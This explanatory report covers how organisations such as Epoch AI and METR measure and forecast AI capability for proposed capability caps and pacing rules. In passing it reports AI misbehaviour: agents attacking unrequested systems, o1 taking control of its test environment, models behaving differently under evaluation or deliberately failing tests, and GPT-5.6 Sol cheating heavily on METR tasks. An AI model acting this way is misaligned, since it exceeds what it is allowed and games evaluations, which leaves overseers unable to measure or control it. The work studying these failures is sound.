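# Organizations building the predictive science of AI capability

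## What a limit on AI capability needs from measurement

The predictive science of AI capability is the attempt to measure how much an AI system can do, state how far off the measurement may be, and forecast what systems not yet built will be able to do. People in this young field work at research nonprofits, government institutes, AI companies and universities, and some are professional forecasters.

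Much of the interest in the field comes from proposals for a capability cap, a rule that forbids building or releasing an AI system above a stated level of capability. Legislators would have to define that level, and someone would have to determine whether a given system exceeds it. Chemists settled both matters long ago for lead in drinking water, but people still disagree about what a test of AI capability should measure.

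### How developers build and test a model

Companies build a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a very large body of writing. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards successful behaviour. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants in this later stage, and that this stage does not affect pretraining loss.

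Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. As it grows, pretraining loss falls in fairly regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Many rules use training compute because developers can count it and know it in advance. But models also use compute each time they run, and since 2024 developers have made large gains by letting models work longer on each question. Training compute doesn't account for those gains.

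Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. This happened to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that was a standard benchmark for several years.

Scores depend on the tester too. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools such as a code editor, more computing power or further training. A careless tester will get a low score from a strong model. So a benchmark result is usually closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an estimate of it, though the score may be too high if the training data included the questions.

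### Who wants a limit, and on what

In October 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks), published a plan called *A Narrow Path*. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, would add an international oversight system similar to the one for nuclear technology. Phase 2, Flourishing, aims for powerful AI under human control, which would depend on a "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement). ControlAI says that nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before developing it, and that methods for measuring its competence afterwards are very limited.

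In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, compared the study of intelligence today to the study of heat before anyone could measure temperature. Miotti argued that with a real measure of intelligence, regulators could find the level at which a system becomes able to overpower people, apply a safety factor as engineers do, and allow everything below the resulting limit.

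The limit comes in the plan's first phase, but the science that would define it comes in the last. In the meantime, ControlAI relies mostly on training compute, which Miotti called a very good proxy, but still a proxy. Because algorithms improve, the same compute produces more capable systems each year, so the plan has a second trigger. Testers would compare AI systems with human remote workers, and a system that outperformed them would count as having crossed the compute threshold, even if it was trained with much less compute. Miotti prefers this kind of comparison to ordinary benchmarks, which mostly rank AI systems against each other and give policymakers little idea of whether any of them could replace a salesperson.

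Gus Docker, the podcast's host, objected that engineers often have a working product long before anyone has the theory, as with the steam engine. Miotti answered that people can learn from an exploded factory or a crashed plane, but may not get a second try with a technology whose failure affects everyone. That answer depends on the premise that the first failure could be too severe to recover from. Miotti also argued, without relying on this premise, that measurement can begin crudely, with economists and government institutes testing AI systems on tasks people do for pay, and that theory can follow.

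The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to cap compute directly. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023; current version March 2025) gives example limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. According to the essay's website, the cap targets systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, which developers must not build until they can guarantee that the systems are secure. Both law and hardware would enforce the limit. The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute, with a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

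A compute cap is attractive because it removes most of the measurement problem. The unit is exact, and a developer knows the total before starting. A cap still needs accounting rules. Under Aguirre's rules, the total for a fine-tuned model (one with extra training for some purpose) includes the compute used to train the original model, and the total for a small model that learned from a larger model's output includes the compute used to train the larger one. Trials that people looked at and discarded do not count. The rules cannot ensure a stable relation between the number of operations and how dangerous a model is.

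In 2026, employees of frontier AI companies took up the argument under the name of pacing, which means deliberately setting the speed of frontier AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, and said that the world lacks those tools today. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean moderating when developers may build AIs above a specified capability level, which would make it a capability cap that changes over time.

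Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then attempting global coordination. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

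Other proposals would limit different quantities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the compute that companies use for capability research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will probably try to pace AI soon, and complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice. If nobody works that out now, Leicht expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later.

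The supporters also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious push for an international deal. His organization, the AI Futures Project, had already called for a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported in July. The choice between a domestic limit and a treaty affects what kind of measurement is needed, because a domestic limit needs a measure that a handful of American companies can accept, while a treaty needs one that a rival government will trust even when the results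 are unfavorable to it.

### What an enforceable cap needs

Whichever limit is adopted, enforcing it requires six things: a scale, a threshold tied to danger, a known margin of error, a prediction of capability before training, resistance to gaming, and a body with the access and authority to decide. To see why, suppose a parliament worries about AI that could help amateurs build biological weapons or carry on AI research without people, and passes a one-line law banning any system above level 100. A company called Halden has a model on the market and is planning a larger one.

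Parliament's law doesn't say what the levels measure. Halden picks a 100-question benchmark on which its model gets 70 right. No model can score above 100, so the law will never restrict anyone. A usable scale must be able to measure systems more capable than today's best and rank models with very different strengths in a single order.

A measure with equal steps would be better still, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has them. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a large gain in underlying ability or hardly any, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. This matters more for a limit on how fast capability grows than for a cap. An official can enforce a cap using a measure that only ranks systems, because they only need to know whether a system is above or below a line. A limit of "no more than ten levels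 a year" means little unless the levels are the same size, and the same is true of a safety margin of ten levels.

Even with a good scale, someone has to connect the law's limit to harm. If parliament chose 100 because it is a round number, Halden's next model could score 85, and so be legal, but still be a competent guide to making a pathogen. Or the danger might begin only at 140, and the country would give up years of useful systems without being any safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, describes how some developers connect capability to harm for particular dangers. They specify in advance a capability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. An evaluator can then have novices simulate the key steps of an attack, some with the model and some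 without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

That method gives a threshold for one danger at a time, but a cap on general capability has to cover dangers that nobody has listed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a reason to want such a cap, arguing that more capable models are likely to have unexpected dangerous capabilities. One existing compromise is the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a safety policy for a developer whose models are still behind the frontier. It sets a general capability threshold in benchmark scores, and stricter measures take effect if a model exceeds it. The threshold is deliberately low because simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. A low threshold costs little money for a company far from the frontier, but at the frontier every point of caution is expensive, so a developer there will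 need better evidence for its threshold than the wish to leave a margin.

Companies would build right up to the limit, so there would be many close cases, and their legality would depend on how the law treats measurement error. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale estimated from many benchmarks. The data with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the legal limit were 155 on that scale, the best estimate would be under the limit, but much of the interval would be over it. The model would be legal if the law banned only systems clearly above the limit, and illegal if developers had to show that their systems were clearly below it. Parliament would have to choose between these rules, and it would not know it had that choice unless the error was stated.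 A statistical interval also doesn't cover every source of error. If Halden's testers did a poor job of elicitation, a system's true level is higher than its score, and there is no way to calculate how much higher from the scores alone.

A ban on building models above a capability limit requires predicting capability before training, while a ban on release can rely on measuring the finished model. If Halden expects level 95, trains for four months and gets 108, it has already broken the law, and it now holds a model that its staff could use and others could steal. Miotti contrasts AI developers, who do not know what a model can do until the training run is over, with bridge developers, who know what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. Scaling laws help somewhat. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that when most progress came from bigger pretraining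 runs, regulators could track the resources companies were using and roughly predict what a run would produce. The Pre-Frontier framework relies on the same relationship between resources and capability when it has the developer forecast how much training compute would take a model over the threshold.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but such a forecast doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that follows. Second, trends can change. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted only a little over half of the later gain.

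Companies currently want high scores, and Miotti complained that developers optimize models directly for the tests, sometimes with the test content in the training data. Under a cap, Halden instead has an incentive to cheat by scoring 99. It can make little effort to elicit the model's full capability, or train the model to fail the questions that the ministry uses. A benchmark with public questions offers no defence, and most existing benchmarks were built when nobody gained by failing them. Developers could try to get around a cap on compute in other ways, for example by training several models below the limit and merging them, or by using the compute when the model runs instead of when it trains. Pachocki also expects models to become better at noticing when they are under evaluation, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test.

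Finally, suppose that all of this works, but Halden runs the tests itself, reports level 99 and declines to show the records. The ministry then has a law but lacks the facts to apply it. An outside evaluator with the records but no legal power has the opposite problem. METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring AI by time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time), came close to this position with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a high level of access and let it freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and did so. Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning, and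 a company challenging a ban in court would certainly ask to do so.

Anthropic has since published figures, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and where its compute goes. It plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. All of this depends on the company's consent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, when the executive proposing the rules leads a company that is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This concern applies even if Amodei is sincere. Close cases will need a judge, and some have already come up. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model found its assigned challenge broken, gained control of the surrounding test system and solved the challenge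 from there. People disagreed about whether that counted as breaking out. Miotti thought third-party inspectors should decide such cases under clear rules, and the same applies to a score of 99.

No organization meets all six needs. A dash in the table means the need is not a main part of the organization's work.

| Organization | Scale | Threshold tied to danger | Known error | Prediction before training | Resistance to gaming | Access and authority |
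|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | – | Intervals for scores | Trends | – | No authority |
| METR | Time horizon | Risk assessments | Intervals for estimates | Trends | Studies cheating by models | Access by agreement, no authority |
| National AI security institutes | – | Tests for dangerous abilities | – | – | – | Testing before release, largely by agreement |
| EU AI Office | Training compute | Legal line at 10^25 FLOP | – | Compute is known in advance | – | Legal powers |
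| AI companies | Pretraining loss | Their own danger thresholds | – | Scaling laws | – | Full access to their own models |
| Academic groups and forecasters | – | – | – | Capability forecasts | – | Mostly public data |

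## How Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI development and publishes its work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It keeps a database of AI models with estimates of their training compute, runs several benchmarks itself and collects other people's results on dozens more. Its main answer to the measurement problem is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch has full rights over the index. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index.

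The index exists because any one benchmark is useful only for a short time. In data from Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students. Less than two and a half years later, GPT-5 got 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. GSM8K is too easy to measure how much better GPT-5 is, and GPT-4 would have scored about zero on FrontierMath. Tracking progress across those years therefore requires connecting the tests.

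### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores level off near zero for models far below that point and near 100% for models far above it. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentler slope, so it can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

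Only the scores are known at the start. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the real scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, call this kind of formula an item response model. They use it to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together, so that they can compare students who sat different exams. An item is usually a single question, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item because many developers publish only a total score. This lets them include far more benchmarks, but it also means that a benchmark split in half and entered as two items would count about twice as much, even though the models' answers were the same.

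### A worked example

Suppose three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have taken some of two tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | – |
| Birch | 88% | 12% |
| Cedar | – | 73% |

Ash and Cedar have no test in common. If we set both slopes to 1 for simplicity, the formula rearranges to C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. The logarithm is about −2 for a score of 12%, 0 for 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%.

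If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0, Ash's capability is also 0, because it scored 50% on that test, and Birch's is 2. Birch got 12% on the hard test, so that test must be 2 units above Birch, at 4. Cedar is 1 unit above the hard test, at 5. Birch took both tests, which is enough to place Ash and Cedar on the same scale. The scale also predicts scores that someone could check, about 99% for Cedar on the easy test and about 2% for Ash on the hard one.

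The choice of 0 for the easy test was arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed values, much as the Celsius scale was set by the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. If Ash and Cedar were those two models, Epoch AI would multiply each capability by 4 and add 130, and Birch would get 138.

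The link is fragile when it depends on one model. Suppose the hard test has 50 questions and Birch got 6 of them right. With two more lucky guesses, Birch would score 16%, the hard test's estimated difficulty would drop from 4 to about 3.7, and Cedar would drop from 5 to about 4.7 even though its answers stayed the same. The slope matters even more. If the hard test's slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put that test at 3 and Cedar at 3.5. Cedar would still be the best model, but its lead over Birch would be half as large.

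The real index has many models in Birch's position, though the data are still sparse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. To keep the links reasonably strong, Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. The scale is weakest at the top, the end a regulator would mostly care about, where the newest benchmarks have few high scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks.

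### Whether one number is enough

The formula assumes that a single number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. The assumption works better than one might expect because a model that does well at one kind of task usually does well at others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically.

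Some of the exceptions to the formula form a pattern. Claude models score higher than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. An earlier Epoch analysis found that a second number would capture much of the remaining variation. Epoch called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

Specialized models are the more serious exception for a cap. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model that is highly capable in one field and poor elsewhere may get a low ECI. A cap on the index would therefore not stop a company from building a system that was highly capable in virology and little else. Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a law could set limits on several such scales, but someone would then have to decide in advance which fields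 are dangerous. A cap on general capability appeals to people partly because it seems to avoid that decision.

### Current scores and the trend

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with a score of 162.5, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 161.6. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3. It came out in July with a score between those of the American record-holders from February and March, so it was four or five months behind the American models.

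The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Record-setting models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The division between the two groups is rough, because Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. The two rates are also based on only 13 and 10 models.

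Many curves could fit so few points, and the choice matters a great deal to anyone planning several years ahead. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight candidates, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of the record, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more AI model to the fitted data and repeated the test. It did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools.

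Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, a pair of straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves also predicted it well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

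A pacing authority would also want to know quickly if the trend changed again. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method detects such changes. It usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to look more closely, and the false-alarm rate is too high for it to justify much more.

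### Measurement error in months

Epoch estimates its margins of error with a method called the bootstrap. It builds 500 datasets by drawing results at random from the real one, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the formula to each dataset. A 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the resulting estimates.

At 14 points a year, one point on the index is about 26 days of progress at the frontier. Days are a more practical unit than points for the intervals in Epoch AI's September data.

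| Model | Score | 90% interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | 4½ |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 5½ |

The intervals grow as scores rise, so the index is least precise for the models that a cap would apply to. Anchoring is probably part of the reason. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is 150 by definition, and uncertainty about the size of a unit adds up with distance from that point. The most capable models have also saturated more of the benchmarks, so fewer of their results are informative.

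Suppose the legal limit is 160 and the interval is as wide as Fable 5's. A company's model could have a best estimate of up to about 163 if the law banned only clear breaches, but only about 157 if the company had to prove that it complied. The burden of proof would therefore make a difference of five and a half months of frontier progress.

Intervals also change after a model's release. The wide interval for Gemini 3 Pro quoted earlier, 151.5 to 158.4, comes from Epoch AI's fit to data up to December 2025, when the model had been out for about a month. It spans about half a year of progress at the current rate. By the following September, it had shrunk to about three months. Under a limit of 155, the added evidence would have moved the model from doubtful to almost certainly legal, although the model itself had not changed. A regulator has to decide when the model is new, before that evidence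 is available.

The earlier fit also put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but by September GPT-5.2 was very slightly ahead. Such changes are normal because new results alter the whole fit, and Epoch AI says it may also revisit the two anchors. Researchers can work with a changing index, but a law probably needs a frozen version with a fixed list of benchmarks. That version would slowly saturate as models improved, so legislators would need a procedure for moving to a new one without quietly raising or lowering the limit.

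Poor elicitation, such as overlooking a reasoning setting, can lower a model's ECI by several points, and the intervals do not cover this error. Epoch AI's older data include Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without a budget for extended reasoning. With the budget, it scored 78% on the competition mathematics problems and had an ECI of 142.5. Without it, the model scored 36% and had an ECI of 138.1. The difference in ECI is equivalent to almost four months of progress.

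Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers optimize for well-known tests by comparing benchmarks that major AI companies report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Measured capabilities were about two and a half months of progress higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that chance could explain. This is mildly reassuring about inflated scores, but it is no evidence about deflated ones, since no company in the data had a reason to score low.

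### Do equal steps matter?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis rejects this claim, both for Epoch's scale and for every other measure of AI capability. He argues that the scale's spacing comes from the logistic curve Epoch's researchers chose rather than from anything they found in the models.

The distances between scores on the scale depend on the curve used. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 50% to 88% worth 2 units, and a rise from 88% to 98% worth almost as much. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the second rise only about a quarter as large as the first. The two versions predicted scores about equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer one set of distances over the other.

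Lewis considers this a fairly small problem in practice, because the broad trend looks much the same whichever curve one picks. Even replacing the scores with the models' ranks, which removes the distances, gives a similar chart. He worries more about the benchmarks, which people design to separate the models of the day. If newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. The formula is supposed to correct for this through the slopes, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, and Lewis sees no reason to believe that. He finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about one and a half times as steep as earlier ones. Many of the newer benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may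 therefore come from the benchmarks.

Epoch's April comparison is a partial answer, since two other measures also accelerated. Lewis replies that those measures also switch from one kind of test to another at about the same level of ability. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits his explanation, but it also fits Epoch's, which is that developers had not trained models for that kind of test. Lewis doesn't claim to have settled the matter. The safest reading is that models improved a great deal after 2024, but that the exact ratio between 14 and 6 is unreliable.

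A cap can still do most of its job despite this objection, because it only requires that models be ranked in the right order. A law that banned any model scoring higher than GPT-5.5 Pro would not depend on the distances between scores. Neither would a rule that the top of a model's 90% interval must be below the limit, because stretching the scale would move the interval and the limit together. The same is true of pacing by stages, in which officials set a new, higher cap each time developers meet a safety milestone.

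Speed limits and safety margins measured in points require equal steps on the scale, and so do some ways of choosing a maximum score. Suppose tests find that a model scoring 155 is harmless and one scoring 165 is dangerous. Setting the limit at 155 assumes only that the scale ranks models correctly and that danger rises with the score. Setting it at 160 because that is halfway also assumes that the steps are equal, which nobody has established.

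A forecaster needs a scale on which progress follows a regular pattern, and can test whether it does by predicting later models, as Epoch AI did in April. The steps on the scale needn't be equal in any deeper sense. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Both scales can be useful for prediction, but that doesn't mean either shows the true shape of AI progress. Even on its own scale, the index does not give a tight forecast. Epoch AI's trend line predicts that a new record-setting model on 3 December 2026 would score 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. That interval covers more than eight months of progress at the trend rate, and it assumes that the trend has held.

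### Models that tie on the index

A legal cap that depends only on how models rank still needs a ranking that reflects what the law is meant to regulate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are only about a tenth of a point apart in Epoch AI's September data, so a cap in ECI points would treat them alike, even though they could differ a good deal at a particular kind of work.

Suppose a research group gave both models tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. One model might score much higher than the other.

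Such a result could occur even if Epoch had calculated the index correctly, because benchmarks that reward strong coding and mathematics may overlook some of the skills that make a good research assistant. But a cap aimed at AI that can do AI research without people would have to account for those skills.

Hand-grading could fill part of the gap, but it takes skilled people's time for every model and every task. Using AI graders would save some of that time, though people would still have to check a sample of the grades because AI graders can favor their own output.

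## How METR measures AI by the length of tasks it completes

METR measures AI in a unit that everybody knows, the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. A score of 160 on Epoch AI's index, by contrast, means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two scales. Epoch can combine dozens of benchmarks because it doesn't tie its scale to anything outside them, but this makes the scores harder to interpret. METR needs tasks that people have been timed on, because it ties its scale to human time.

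### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, divides these into 66 one-step tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 tasks from the HCAST set that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A short task may be to find a fact that is easy to look up online, and a longer one may be to write a program that sorts data into classes. A computer scores the answers.

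METR first times people doing the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so successes in one hour and in four hours give a length of two hours. A typical task has about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's value instead.

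METR then connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. The model and scaffold together make an agent. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and the agent then attempts each task in the main set six times. Programs and people search the runs for cheating, and several reviewers decide which runs to rescore. The computing could in theory take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

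Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch uses, to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side falls by β each time the task length doubles, and α sets how high it starts. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, which gives

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β) minutes.

An agent might succeed in 95% of its runs on 4-minute tasks, 77% on 32-minute tasks and 35% on 256-minute tasks. The left side of the formula is then about 3, 1.2 and −0.6. Each length is three doublings above the last, and the left side drops by 1.8 each time, so β is 0.6. Going back two doublings, from 4 minutes to 1 minute, gives an α of 4.2. Dividing 4.2 by 0.6 gives 7, and 2^7 is 128, so the agent's time horizon is 128 minutes, a little over two hours. The suite needn't contain a task of that length.

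Such a figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs on a task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running one task six times therefore provides much weaker evidence than running six different tasks once each.

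The 50% standard is also a choice. The agent in the example has an 80% horizon of only 26 minutes, which is more relevant to an employer who needs reliable work. Its 20% horizon is more than ten hours, which could matter more to a regulator, since even one successful cyberattack in five attempts may be unacceptable. But in a January note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) warned that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so improvement on very long tasks can flatten it and lower an agent's 80% horizon, even if the agent got no worse at anything.

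### Where the tasks run out

The method works only if the suite contains enough tasks that the agent fails. When an agent completes nearly every task of up to eight hours, a few dozen longer tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. The expanded suite reached this point almost immediately, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described it as nearly saturated.

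METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human completion times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used.

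Small decisions in the analysis also begin to affect the results when so few tasks determine the curve. In March METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fit. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the range between a low and a high estimate covers 3.6 × log₂(high ÷ low) months of progress. The 20% correction is equivalent to a little over one month, the interval for Mythos Preview to almost ten, and the interval for Opus 4.6 to thirteen.

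Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5, a later and stronger model, covers five and a half months. A small part of the difference in width arises because Epoch reports 90% intervals, which are somewhat narrower than 95% intervals on the same data. The difference is mainly due to METR's old suite being less precise near the top of its range.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR had a good chance of spotting the cheating because it had access to the model's raw reasoning, but it had more difficulty deciding how to score it.

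METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. That rule gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares to the result for Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours, but this removed the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a strong model. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

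| Model | Source of the spread | Range in hours | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Statistical interval | 8.5 to 55 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Statistical interval | 5.3 to 66 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counted as failure or as success | 11.3 to over 270 | Over 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Statistical interval without the cheating runs | 13 to 11,400 | 35 |

Sol was an extreme case but not the first. gentic.news, relaying an observer's account, reported a time horizon for GPT-5.4 of about 5.7 hours under the standard rule and about 13 hours when cheating runs counted as successes, a difference equivalent to just over four months of progress.

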